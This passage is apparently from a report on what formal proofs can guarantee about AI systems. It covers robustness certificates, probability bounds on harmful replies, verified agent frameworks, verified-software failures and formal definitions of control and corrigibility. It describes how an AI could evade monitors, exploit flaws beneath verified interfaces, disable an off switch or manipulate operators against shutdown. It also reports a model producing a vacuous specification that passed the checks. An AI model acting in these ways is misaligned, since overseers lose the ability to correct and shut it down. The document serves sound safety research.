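The theorem is exact, but nobody can run the network on all possible noisy copies, so the user has to estimate p from a sample. If 1,000 copies all receive the same label, the user can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.993. This gives a radius of about 2.46σ. To double the radius with the same noise, the user would need about 16 million copies, again all with the same label. More noise also extends the radius but makes the images harder to recognise.

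The method only needs to run the network, so a larger network only increases the computation required. But the guarantee is statistical. If a developer issued 10,000 certificates at 99.9% confidence, up to about ten, on average, would rest on an overestimate of p. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't hold if an operator saves time by running the original network once instead.

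### Language models

Proofs about text are harder than proofs about images because a tool can't pass every possible prompt through the network as a range of numbers. If a model's vocabulary has V tokens (words and word fragments), the number of prompts of up to n tokens grows as Vⁿ (*From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, 2026). A tool that can only run the model may have to try all of them. GPT-2, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens.

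Some researchers therefore verify a small classifier that reads text after another model has turned it into numbers, as the sentence classifiers in the competition do. One is meant to recognise when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence and found the smallest box that contained the numbers for all of them. The tools had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The winner found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Some of these may not correspond to any real sentence, since most points in a box do not. A rewording that the designers did not think of may also lie outside the box, where a proof does not apply.

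*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a similar idea to GPT-2 itself, which has 124 million parameters. The aim is to certify that the model's next token stays the same when the numbers that represent a text change slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 54% of 50 samples, but attacks showed that some of these certificates were false. A larger safety margin removed all known failures and cut the share of samples certified to 40%. The researchers chose this margin by testing, so the reliability of the certificates depends partly on how good the attacks were at finding false ones.

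*Bounding the probability of a bad reply.* A language model usually chooses each token at random according to probabilities it computes, so one prompt can lead to many replies. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the total probability of the acceptable replies. Its tool builds a tree of possible replies and always extends the most probable unfinished branch. A fixed checking program labels each complete reply acceptable or not.

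The tool keeps running totals of the probability of the acceptable replies it has found, the unacceptable ones, and the branches it has not resolved. If these are 0.70, 0.12 and 0.18, the true probability of an acceptable reply lies between 0.70 and 0.88. The bounds hold whenever the tool stops, and more computing time narrows them.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models, the largest being Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They called a prompt safe if the model's probability of giving an acceptable reply was at least 0.9, and risky otherwise. Of 300 prompts that invited insecure code, the tool certified 155 as risky for Llama and 25 as safe, and could not classify the other 120. Of 300 that invited toxic text, it certified 279 as risky and one as safe. Each prompt took about two minutes.

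These are real guarantees about a large model, but they are narrow. "Safe" here means that at most one reply in ten is bad. Each bound covers one prompt and replies of at most 16 or 32 tokens, and the computation required rises with length. Whether a reply counts as bad depends entirely on the checking program. For toxicity, this program is another neural network, so the theorem concerns what that network would label toxic, which may differ from what a person would.

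Wadhwa and colleagues applied the same tool to two reasoning models. They took samples of reasoning in which the model had drafted secure code, and bounded the probability that its final answer would also be secure. In 22% of these samples for one model and 49% for the other, the answer had more than a 10% chance of being insecure, which an overseer who read only the reasoning would have missed.

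*Sampling from many prompts.* To make claims about many prompts, researchers define a distribution of prompts and sample from it. Wadhwa and colleagues combined this with their exact bounds. They wrapped requests for private email addresses in instructions designed to bypass a model's safeguards, and found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of such prompts were risky for each of the five models.

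Other tools also sample the model's replies. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) reports that C3LLM produces confidence intervals for the risk in multi-turn conversations and can reveal failures that single questions miss. Lumos is a programming language for describing the distribution of prompts. One example in *Lumos* (2025) is a graph of questions that might draw out catastrophic information, with links between questions that have similar meanings. The program draws independent samples from this graph and computes a confidence interval. Sampling requires only the model's replies, so it works on models of any size and on models whose parameters are secret.

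Both tools use Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard way to estimate a proportion from a sample. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. So 300 clean trials rule out a rate above 1% at that confidence level, and it takes about three million to rule out a rate above one in a million. The intervals are also poor at proving that a rare danger exists. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sample without any harmful replies gives a lower bound of zero on the rate of harmful replies, even if the model sometimes produces them.

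The distribution of test prompts is a greater weakness than the sample size. An attacker does not draw prompts at random, and no sample, however large, will include a hidden trigger that the distribution leaves out. Two governments would have to agree that the distribution covers the cases that worry them, which may be as hard as agreeing on a specification.

Guarantees are weaker for long conversations. If a model is at least 99% likely to stay safe in each turn, whatever came before, the simplest lower bound on its chance of staying safe for 100 turns is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) improves on this bound by grouping similar conversation states, and reports tests of the method on six language models.

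A proof can also fix the reply and let the prompt vary. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) sets an upper limit on how likely a model is to give a particular off-topic reply, whatever the prompt. The limit holds even for prompts written by an attacker, which testing a sample of prompts can't guarantee. But nobody can list every off-topic reply, so in practice the paper certifies a finite set of them, and a harmful reply in different words may fall outside that set.

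### Proofs built on an understanding of the network

Bound propagation treats a network as a series of calculations, without using any information about what they accomplish. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a network arrives at its answers. Gross and colleagues (2024) used such explanations to write shorter proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

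The transformers' task was to pick out the largest number in a short list. Accuracy on this task is easy to establish by trying every possible input. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, that means 64⁴, or about 17 million, inputs. If a researcher can show from the parameters that the model attends most to the largest number and then copies it, the proof can instead compare numbers two at a time. This takes only 64² = 4,096 comparisons, plus some allowance for error.

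*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a program takes the model and a proposed explanation and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the model's accuracy. A faithful explanation leads to a tighter bound or a shorter proof, so the bound also measures how good the explanation is. Researchers can therefore test their understanding without relying on whether the explanation sounds convincing. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have continued this work.

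A verifier state would have good reason to want such proofs for large models, because understanding how a model chooses its outputs might help to rule out hidden aims. But Gross and colleagues worked with single-layer transformers that lacked some standard parts. They also found an obstacle that would probably grow with model size. An explanation never accounts for a network's behaviour completely, and the unexplained remainder looks like noise. These small errors may largely cancel, but a worst-case proof has to assume that they all push in the same direction, so the bound gets weaker as they accumulate. The researchers suggest settling for arguments about the typical case, which would not be strict proofs.

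### Robust but wrong

A robustness proof shows that small changes to an input don't change the network's decision, even if that decision is wrong. Kaulen's best-certified network mislabelled about one in six unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. Proving robustness around one of those images would prove that the network makes the same mistake on every nearby image. Certified accuracy excludes these cases, but only where someone has already supplied the right label. There are no agreed labels for questions such as whether an AI system's plan would weaken human control.

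A correct decision can also do harm. A network that reliably recognises a person in a photograph might guide a rescue drone or a weapon, and its certificate would be the same either way. A monitor that output "no threat" for every input would pass every robustness test, however much the input was altered, because its decision would never change.

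## What can be proved about an AI system in a modelled environment, and does it hold in the real one?

Robustness proofs cover a network's output but not the effects of that output. To prove anything about those effects, engineers need a world model, such as the equation for the water tank.

### A greenhouse with an AI at the heater

Suppose an AI controls a unit that can heat or cool a greenhouse. Let x be the number of degrees by which the greenhouse is warmer than the air outside, with a negative number if it is colder. Every hour a fifth of the difference leaks away, and the AI adds u degrees, where u can be anything between −1 and 1. If x′ is the difference an hour later, then

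x′ = 0.8x + u

The plants suffer if the difference exceeds 5 degrees in either direction. If |x| ≤ 5, then |x′| ≤ 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5. So |x| ≤ 5 is an invariant if the greenhouse starts within that range. As with the tank, the bound holds whatever the AI does.

Engineers can also compute the reachable set, which consists of every state the system can get to. Starting from x = 0, the difference lies between −1 and 1 after one hour, between −1.8 and 1.8 after two, and between about −4.46 and 4.46 after ten. After n hours the limit is 5(1 − 0.8ⁿ), which approaches but never reaches 5. Unlike the invariant, the reachable set shows how far the system can go by a given time, but it takes more work to compute. For a system with hundreds of interacting variables, engineers can rarely compute it exactly, so they compute a larger set that contains it.

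A barrier certificate makes that computation unnecessary. It is a function B of the system's state that meets three conditions: B is zero or negative in every starting state, B is positive in every unsafe state, and no step of the system takes B from zero or negative to positive. A system with such a function can never reach an unsafe state. In the greenhouse, B(x) = |x| − 5 works, because B(x′) ≤ 0.8|x| + 1 − 5 = 0.8B(x), so if B(x) isn't positive, B(x′) isn't either. Like other proofs, a barrier certificate can be hard to find, but whoever receives it only has to check the three conditions.

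Suppose the engineers measured the leak badly and the true coefficient is 0.9. The proof still contains no mistake, but the real greenhouse can exceed the bound. From x = 5, the AI can push the difference to 5.5, then to 5.95, and the difference approaches 10 if the AI keeps the heater on full.

The engineers could have allowed for their uncertainty by letting the coefficient take any value from 0.7 to 0.9, even a different one each hour. If |x| ≤ 10, then |x′| ≤ 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. This model is a sound overapproximation of both greenhouses, so the bound of 10 holds whether the true coefficient is 0.8 or 0.9. But it is a weaker bound, and it can't show that plants that suffer at 5 degrees are safe. If the engineers couldn't rule out a coefficient of 1, meaning a greenhouse that leaks no heat, they couldn't prove any bound, because the AI could add a degree every hour forever.

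All of these proofs fail if something outside the equation changes x. If the outdoor temperature drops by 12 degrees in an hour, x jumps by 12. The AI might also be able to change x in a way the equation omits, such as by emailing the gardener to ask for a second heater. The engineers could add a term for outside disturbances of up to 12 degrees an hour, but the best bound would then be (1 + 12)/0.1 = 130 degrees, which is true but too loose to be useful. They would need to know more about the weather to get a tighter bound.

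### Proofs about the software around a model

A language model only produces text. To open a file or send an email, it needs software called an agentic framework, which reads the text and carries out the actions it requests. In an approach they call containment verification, Moon and Varshney prove that such a framework enforces a policy whatever action the model requests. They treat the model as a procedure with unknown contents that may return any action of certain permitted types, just as the greenhouse proof allowed any u between −1 and 1.

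The theorem relates two descriptions of the framework. A simple one sets out what may happen at the boundary between the AI and the outside world, and a detailed one sets out how the software operates. The theorem has three conditions. The simple version must obey the policy for every possible sequence of requests, every step of the detailed version must match a step of the simple one, with a matching external event, and the policy must carry over from the simple version to the detailed one. If these conditions hold, every event the detailed version produces obeys the policy, whatever the AI requests. The proof works like the one for the tank, because the two versions start in matching states and every step keeps them matched. A program called Dafny checks the proof.

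Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework with four types of action. The verified software reads files only inside a chosen folder, calls only approved tools, and stops after a set number of steps. It does not carry out any other request from the model.

Moon and Varshney had two of Anthropic's Claude models write the specifications and proofs. The model drafting the safety property normally could not see the framework's code, so that it couldn't simply describe what the code already did. For comparison, they also let it see the code. In one case the template for the property had no suitable place to record what the program was doing, and the model left the record empty. A rule about every entry in a list is automatically true if the list is empty, so Dafny accepted the proof. Three automatic checks designed to catch worthless specifications also passed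 it. A state that received this certificate would have had a valid proof of a rule that checked none of the program's actions.

The theorem covers only events in the model. To apply it to a running system, Moon and Varshney must assume what they call effect exclusivity, which means that the AI can affect the outside world only through the verified interface. This assumption fails if the AI can exploit a fault in the programming language, the operating system or the hardware. They mention a flaw in Linux that went unnoticed for nearly a decade, and recommend running the verified framework inside ordinary isolation software as a second layer.

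The strength of the guarantee also depends on which actions the interface offers. If one of the approved tools is a command line that runs any program the model writes, the theorem proves little more than that the model used the command line. Coding agents usually need such a tool. Moon and Varshney also exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their method, because these depend on what the AI's words mean. A policy could limit whom the AI may email, but if the gardener is on the list, the AI can still persuade the gardener to bring the heater.

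Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as AI becomes more capable. This is true of the theorem, which already covers every possible request. The argument is less convincing for effect exclusivity, because a more capable AI is better at finding ways around the interface. They reply that people can trace and repair such gaps however capable the model is, but people would have to find them before the AI does.

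### Dickson and Ammann on world models

Some critics doubt that anyone can write good enough equations for the situations that matter. Dickson, in a passage that Ammann quotes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that proofs will only ever concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers obtained a guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but they had no proof that it would land safely, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software. Dickson adds that modellers would need detailed data about the world's initial state, and that any guarantees would hold only for short periods.

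Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about models, but says that a model can be accurate without being exact. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact temperature. The model also doesn't need complete data about the starting state. The greenhouse proof works for any starting value between −5 and 5, so the engineers only need to know that the true value is in that range.

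Ammann's most ambitious example is predicting whether a new virus is harmful. Dickson thinks this would take a simulation of the whole human body. Ammann says it would be enough to model every pairing of a protein the virus can make with a protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus can't infect a person. Like most overapproximations, this test would also reject some useful gene therapies. But it is only sound if the model includes every way into a cell. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a model that listed the proteins without their sugars could pass them as safe. A biologist would add the sugars, but a proof checker would not detect that they were missing. The virus might also mutate after the test.

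People are harder still to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model could allow a set of behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do, and the proof would have to hold for all of them. A car's physical limits restrict what a driver on a motorway can do. But an engineer in charge of an AI system may be able to switch off its safeguards, and a model that allows for this supports hardly any guarantee. Ammann concedes that the method is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do.

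Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that good enough models must be possible. An AI that could seize control would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which it could do only if the world were predictable enough to model. But the AI would need a good model of only one route to success, whereas a guarantee needs a model that covers every route. An AI's ability to predict one route doesn't show that people can model them all.

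They also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This helps a suspicious government, which can argue about a written equation more easily than about an engineer's intuition.

Ammann also wants a monitor to compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch the system to a more cautious mode if they differ. In the greenhouse with the true coefficient of 0.9, each hourly prediction is wrong by a tenth of x. At x = 3 the error is 0.3 degrees, which a decent thermometer would detect before x reached 5.

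She also describes the black-box simplex architecture, in which a simple backup controller takes over before the advanced one can push the system into a state from which the backup couldn't recover. Suppose the greenhouse's backup turns the unit off whenever the difference exceeds 4.4 degrees. At or below 4.4, the AI can raise the difference to at most 0.9 × 4.4 + 1 = 4.96. Between 4.4 and 5 the unit is off, so an hour later the difference is at most 4.5. This restores the bound of 5 for every coefficient up to 0.9, and the engineers only had to look one hour ahead.

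This is a strong reply to Dickson when a safe fallback exists and the warning comes in time. But nobody can safely turn off a self-driving car's controller mid-journey, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, so the car needs a backup that can bring it to a stop. The greenhouse monitor would notice the cold night only after x had jumped. And an AI with hidden aims could wait for a moment when the monitor would react too late.

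Dalrymple and colleagues propose approving a system for a limited period, after which it must stop or enter a safe mode unless its operators can verify it again. They calculate that if the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a system that takes one step a minute, with ε equal to one in 10,000, this minimum probability is 99.4% for an hour, 87% for a day and 36% for a week.

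In the greenhouse, a guarantee over a short horizon can hold even if its proof used the wrong coefficient. If the true coefficient is 0.9 and the difference starts at zero, the difference can't pass 5 degrees until the seventh hour, so a six-hour guarantee would hold. But a week of one-hour approvals carries the same risk as one week-long approval, unless the engineers compare the model with new measurements at each renewal. Short approvals would also do little about a gradual loss of control, in which no single hour looks dangerous.

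### What has gone wrong in verified software

Ammann and Dickson are mostly arguing about systems that nobody has built yet. Verified software has existed for long enough to show how proofs fail in practice, and the developers of the seL4 kernel have published an unusually clear account of what theirs depend on. seL4's proofs rule out whole classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The developers assume that:

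- the hardware works as their model predicts and nobody has tampered with it;
- about 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors, and a similar amount on others, are correct;
- about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state;
- devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.

A further proof, that the kernel doesn't leak secrets, covers only the kinds of leak included in the model. The developers know of others, such as measuring how long operations take, and write that there are "no absolute guarantees about the physical world". But the proofs now depend on fewer assumptions. In an earlier paper, *seL4*, the developers also had to assume that the compiler, which translates the source code for the processor, was correct. On supported processors, an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output.

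Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, point out that new observations can overturn a claim that a real system is secure, even if the proof behind it is sound. In a "row-hammer" attack, for example, a program accesses some memory cells so often that it changes others nearby. The attack makes the real computer unsafe without invalidating the proof, because formal models were built on the assumption that a cell changes only when a program writes to it.

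Overapproximation would not have helped unless somebody had thought of the effect, because the greenhouse's engineers can widen the range of a coefficient only if they know to include it in the model. The record supports Dickson on this point. It also gives some support to Ammann's view that explicit assumptions are valuable, because once researchers know about such an attack, they can find the assumption it breaks and correct the model.

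Even experts find it hard to work out what a proof covers. According to Murray and van Oorschot, the computer scientist Benjamin Pierce took about a week to understand what the main seL4 theorem claimed well enough to teach it. They also counted more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's own website says that the proofs give no such assurance. A minister who hears that another country's AI system has been "proved safe" could easily assume that the proof covers more than it does.

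*Bugs in systems that had proofs.* Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each makes several computers work together as one service, even when messages go astray or machines crash, and each came with machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs:

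| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Software connecting the verified code to the network, the disks and its users | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The last row is impressive because Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. In four comparable systems without proofs, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year. The comparison is rough, because the unverified systems were larger, had far more users and were scrutinised differently.

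Most of the 16 bugs were in components of a few hundred lines and came from wrong assumptions about the unverified software those components connected to. Chapar's method assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent messages in a way that could lose or duplicate them. If an old message arrived a second time, it could overwrite newer data. Ammann's remedy would have worked here, because network engineers know that messages can arrive twice, and the proof could have allowed for it.

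The faults in the tools were more alarming. When the proving program crashed, one of IronFleet's tools misread the output and reported that the software had passed. The proving program supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it came with incompatible libraries, so the tool would approve any program, even one that asserted something false. IronFleet's specification also didn't cover duplicate requests. The researchers disabled IronFleet's protection against them by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant the specification to cover duplicates.

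Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs, so ordinary testing can catch many of the failures that proofs do not rule out. A verifier state would want the results of such tests as well as the certificate.

AI has since made the search much faster. For the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a programmer gave Claude a file-compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified in the proof language Lean. The main theorem stated that compressing and then decompressing any data of less than a gigabyte returns the original. The programmer removed the theorems so that Claude wouldn't know the code had been verified. Claude set up automated tests that ran for about 19 hours and tried more than 105 million inputs. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found a buffer overflow in the software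 that runs Lean programs, which affected every version of Lean 4. They also found a way to crash the program's archive reader, which nobody had verified.

Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern nine years earlier, but this time an AI did most of the searching, in about a day. This also matters for effect exclusivity, because an AI trying to get round a verified framework would look for such faults in the software underneath it.

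*Forged proofs.* Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the core of the verification tools, the part that reasons about proofs. But in July 2026 somebody published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and two separately written checkers accepted it, according to the security site Openwall (2026). Three days later, a programmer traced the false proof to a bug in Lean's kernel, the core of its checker. According to the release note for the repair (Lean, 2026), a malicious program could have made the kernel accept any theorem, even a contradiction. The second checker, Nanoda, did not have this bug, but a single forged proof could exploit a different bug in each checker.

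A government that accepted proofs from a rival would have to expect forgery attempts like this. Keeping its own checker's code secret would protect it better, because a forger can't easily exploit a flaw in a program they have never seen.

### The arithmetic of model error

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much a small doubt about a model can matter. Let X be the harm and A the event that the argument for safety is sound. Then

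P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A proof supplies only P(X | A), the chance of harm if the argument is sound. Suppose engineers have proved that this is one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that their model is wrong, and a 10% chance of harm if it is, then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

The total risk is about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the proved figure of one in a million. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong. Halving that chance would nearly halve the total, while lowering the proved figure to one in a billion would hardly change it.

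The 1% and the 10% are only illustrations, and Ord and colleagues stress how hard such figures are to estimate. They do offer some evidence that serious arguments fail fairly often. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted. Ord and colleagues also describe how a reasoning flaw in the safety case for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States went unnoticed until the machine had been running for five years.

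Formal verification reduces some of this doubt. Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail through errors in its theory, its model or its calculations. One analysis used in the Brookhaven case took about 30 steps, and they note that a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. A good proof checker removes nearly all the calculation errors but leaves the other two kinds.

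Models can contain very large errors even when skilled experts build them and know how much is at stake. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium in the bomb. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

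The example's 10% chance that a model error leads to harm may be too low for AI. A bridge will often stand despite a small error in its designers' model, because the wind strains the weak point only by chance. An AI with hidden aims or a human attacker might search for the weak point. If the chance of harm were 50%, the risk in the example would rise to about one in 200.

A second safeguard can reduce the risk, but it has to fail for different reasons than the first. If engineers add a physical barrier that prevents nine out of ten of the harms that a model error would otherwise cause, the risk falls to about one in 10,000. By contrast, two proofs that rely on the same mistaken description of a processor will fail together, so the second adds almost no protection.

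Two governments could therefore accept the same proof and still disagree widely about the danger. If the prover state puts the chance of a model error at 0.1% and the verifier state puts it at 10%, and both expect harm in a tenth of such cases, they would estimate the chance of harm at about one in 10,000 and one in 100. To narrow the gap, they would have to compare the model with the real system rather than check the proof again, and the verifier state may not have access to that system.

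## Do proved properties add up to control?

Suppose the two governments settle those disagreements and the verifier state accepts every proof it receives. It then has a collection of theorems, and it wants to conclude that the other country's AI is under control. Written out, the argument has five premises:

- Each declared system meets its specification in its world model.
- Each world model allows everything that can really happen.
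- The declared systems include every system that matters.
- Systems that each meet their specifications are controllable when they operate together.
- The people in charge will use the control they have.

If all five claims are true, the conclusion follows, but the proofs establish only the first. The other four are bridging assumptions. Measurements can support the claim about world models, and inspectors may be able to support the claim about declared systems. The claim that the specifications add up to control is partly logical, so someone might be able to prove it, but only after defining control.

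### A formula for control

Computer scientists already have a notation for what a group can bring about whatever everyone else does. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, developed it for games, such as one in which a system and its environment take turns to move. In this notation, a candidate definition of control is

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ G ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ F off

Reading from right to left:

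- "off" is true in any state in which the AI is not running.
- F means "at some point from now on".
- H stands for people, and ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ means that they have a strategy that ensures what follows, whatever the AI does.
- G means "at every point from now on".
- ∅ is the empty group, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ means that what follows is true whatever anyone does.

The whole formula means that in every state the system can reach, people have a strategy that leads to shutdown.

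Suppose an AI runs on a server with an off button. Every minute, people either press the button or wait, and the AI either works or cuts the button's wire. Pressing the button stops the AI unless it cut the wire in an earlier minute. At the start, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ F off is true, because people can press the button at once. But the whole formula is false, because if they wait, the AI can cut the wire and leave them with no way to stop it. If the engineers move the wire out of the AI's reach, the formula becomes true, whatever the AI is trying to do.

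The formula describes people less well, partly because a strategy can exist that nobody could follow. Suppose there are two switches, one that stops the AI and one that locks it on forever, and nobody can tell which is which. In the basic version of the logic, people have a winning strategy, which is to press the right switch. The 2025 paper *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* uses a stricter version, in which a strategy can depend only on what a player can observe. Under that definition, people with two identical switches have no winning strategy.

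Even the stricter version covers only what people could do, not what they will do. If the AI persuades its operators that pressing the button would kill patients, they may never press it, but the formula remains true because they still could. The formula also treats everyone in H as one player. A real shutdown might need a minister, an engineer and an electricity company to agree, and the AI might only have to persuade one of them to refuse.

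Copies make "off" hard to define. If the model contains one server, the AI counts as off when that server stops, even if a copy is running in another country. The engineers could redefine "off" to mean that no copy is running anywhere, but they would then have to model every computer that could run one.

The formula also sets no deadline, so a shutdown strategy that takes a century would satisfy it. Requiring shutdown within, say, ten minutes would easily fix this. It would be much harder to make the formula account for the harm a shutdown would cause. A country that could no longer feed itself without its AI systems would still satisfy the formula if somebody could turn them off. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as setting goals and achieving them, so by its definition that country would have lost some control.

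### Published definitions

Other researchers have tried to define control by how an AI responds to correction. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the idea of corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. A corrigible AI shuts down when asked, doesn't try to make people press its off switch or stop them from pressing it, ensures that any AI it creates will also shut down when asked, and otherwise does its task.

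Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turned part of this into mathematics. Let U measure how good the outcome is for people, with zero as a neutral level. Their definition, called shutdown instructability, has three conditions:

- Obedience: P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1. The "do" means that the AI would shut down if someone made the request, whether or not anyone actually makes it.
- Vigilance: people request shutdown whenever the information they have implies that letting the AI continue would be worse.
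- Caution: the expected value of U if the AI shuts down is at least zero.

Suppose an AI manages a hospital's supplies. Letting it run is worth +4 on half of days and −6 on the other half, and shutting it down is worth 0. A vigilant manager who can tell the days apart requests shutdown on the bad ones, and an obedient AI complies, so the average daily value is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. If the manager never pays attention, the AI runs every day and the average is (4 − 6)/2 = −1.

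Suppose the hospital has come to depend on the AI, so that shutting it down is worth −10. On bad days a vigilant manager leaves it running, because −6 is better than −10. The average is −1 again, even though the AI would obey any request and the manager makes no mistake. This case satisfies the formula for control but fails the caution condition.

Carey and Everitt prove that the AI is beneficial on average when all three conditions hold. If running it would be worse than shutting it down, a vigilant person asks it to shut down and an obedient AI does. Otherwise, running it is at least as good as shutting it down. The expected value of U is therefore at least what people would get by always shutting the AI down, and caution ensures that this shutdown value is at least zero.

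Carey and Everitt also show why an AI can be beneficial without being under control. An AI could manipulate its user and ignore instructions, but still stop whenever stopping is best for the user, because it has worked out what the user values. The user does well until they want something else, such as for the AI to simply obey them. Carey and Everitt prove that if the AI is obedient and the user is vigilant, the user is protected even when they change their mind, as long as the change doesn't make them less vigilant.

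The paper acknowledges gaps in its definition. An AI could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person would have no reason to stop it because the overall result is good. Vigilance and caution also depend on U, people's true interests, which nobody knows how to write down. If engineers could write it down, they could build an AI to pursue it directly and would have much less need for instructions. "Shutdown" also needs a definition, because switching off a system that has passed its work to other systems may achieve nothing.

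Carey and Everitt define shutdown instructability as a joint property of an AI and a particular person. A certificate about the AI might show a verifier state that the AI is obedient, but it can't show that the operators are vigilant, or that their replacements will be after the next change of government.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to deal with gradual loss of control directly. The AI has five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing its task. A "control meter" L runs from 0, for full human control, to 1, for none. After each action a,

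L(t+1) = min{1, L(t) + η(a) + noise}

where η(a) is the risk that the designer assigns to that action. A corrigible AI may never make a move that is expected to raise the meter more than doing nothing would. It must also pass the same rules on to every AI it creates.

This includes dependence in the definition, but only as far as the designer can recognise it. If the designer assigns zero risk to taking over a hospital's ordering, the measured risk won't rise when the AI takes over ordering at every hospital in the country.

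Nayebi's guarantee for many rounds is also much weaker than the definition. The AI values each round at a fraction γ of the one before. The theorem requires every safety margin to exceed 2Wγ/(1 − γ), where W is the most that the five goals together can be worth in one round. But one of those margins is always smaller than the weight of the fourth goal, which the theorem's other conditions keep below W/4.5. Both requirements can hold only if γ is below one tenth, so the AI has to care less than a ten-billionth as much about what happens ten rounds from now as about the present. An AI that plans a month of work would have to care far more about later rounds. Even if the AI never breaks a rule, the theorem allows a chance of up to exp(−0.9²/200), or 99.6%, that the meter passes 0.9 at some point in 100 rounds. A better proof might improve these figures.

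The definitions treat the difficult cases differently:

| Definition | Manipulation | Copies and other AI it creates | Gradual dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for control | Ignored | Covered only if the model includes them | Ignored |
| Carey and Everitt | Excluded if it stops people from requesting a shutdown they need | Must shut down too | Excluded if shutdown would leave people below the neutral level on average |
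| Nayebi | AI must send only true messages | Must follow the same rules | Measured with risks that the designer chooses |

All of these proofs still rely on assumptions about people or the world. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) states one such assumption openly. It proves that a safety layer keeps an AI corrigible in "non-hostile universes", but warns that a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break that layer. Two rival governments could hardly assume that no such forces exist.

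### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Even if the governments agree on a definition and engineers prove that one system meets it, that proof doesn't cover what many systems can do together. Suppose engineers prove that each of 1,000 AI agents can't move more than $10,000 a day. All 1,000 proofs can be correct, yet the agents could together move $10 million in a day, and a sudden transfer of that size might ruin a small bank.

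A system can be unsafe even if each of its parts has been proved safe on its own. Suppose one agent can read secret files but has no internet access, and another has internet access but can't open the files. Neither can leak a secret alone, but if they can send each other messages, the first can pass the contents of every file to the second, which can then leak them.

The same thing can happen with a single model. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, consider a language model that always finishes its answer, so that a checking program can approve or reject it. If a developer puts the model in a loop, where it acts, reads the result and acts again, the system may never finish. Approving each answer separately also doesn't show that their combined effect is acceptable. Stopping the loop after a fixed number of steps restores the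 guarantee that the system will finish, but the developer still needs to check the whole sequence.

Engineers have a partial remedy called assume-guarantee reasoning. They prove that each component behaves properly as long as its surroundings meet a stated assumption, then prove that the other components meet that assumption. For the 1,000 agents, they could add a small program that issues spending permits. They would prove two things:

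- If an agent holds permits worth p dollars, it spends at most p.
- The permit program never issues more than $50,000 of permits in a day.

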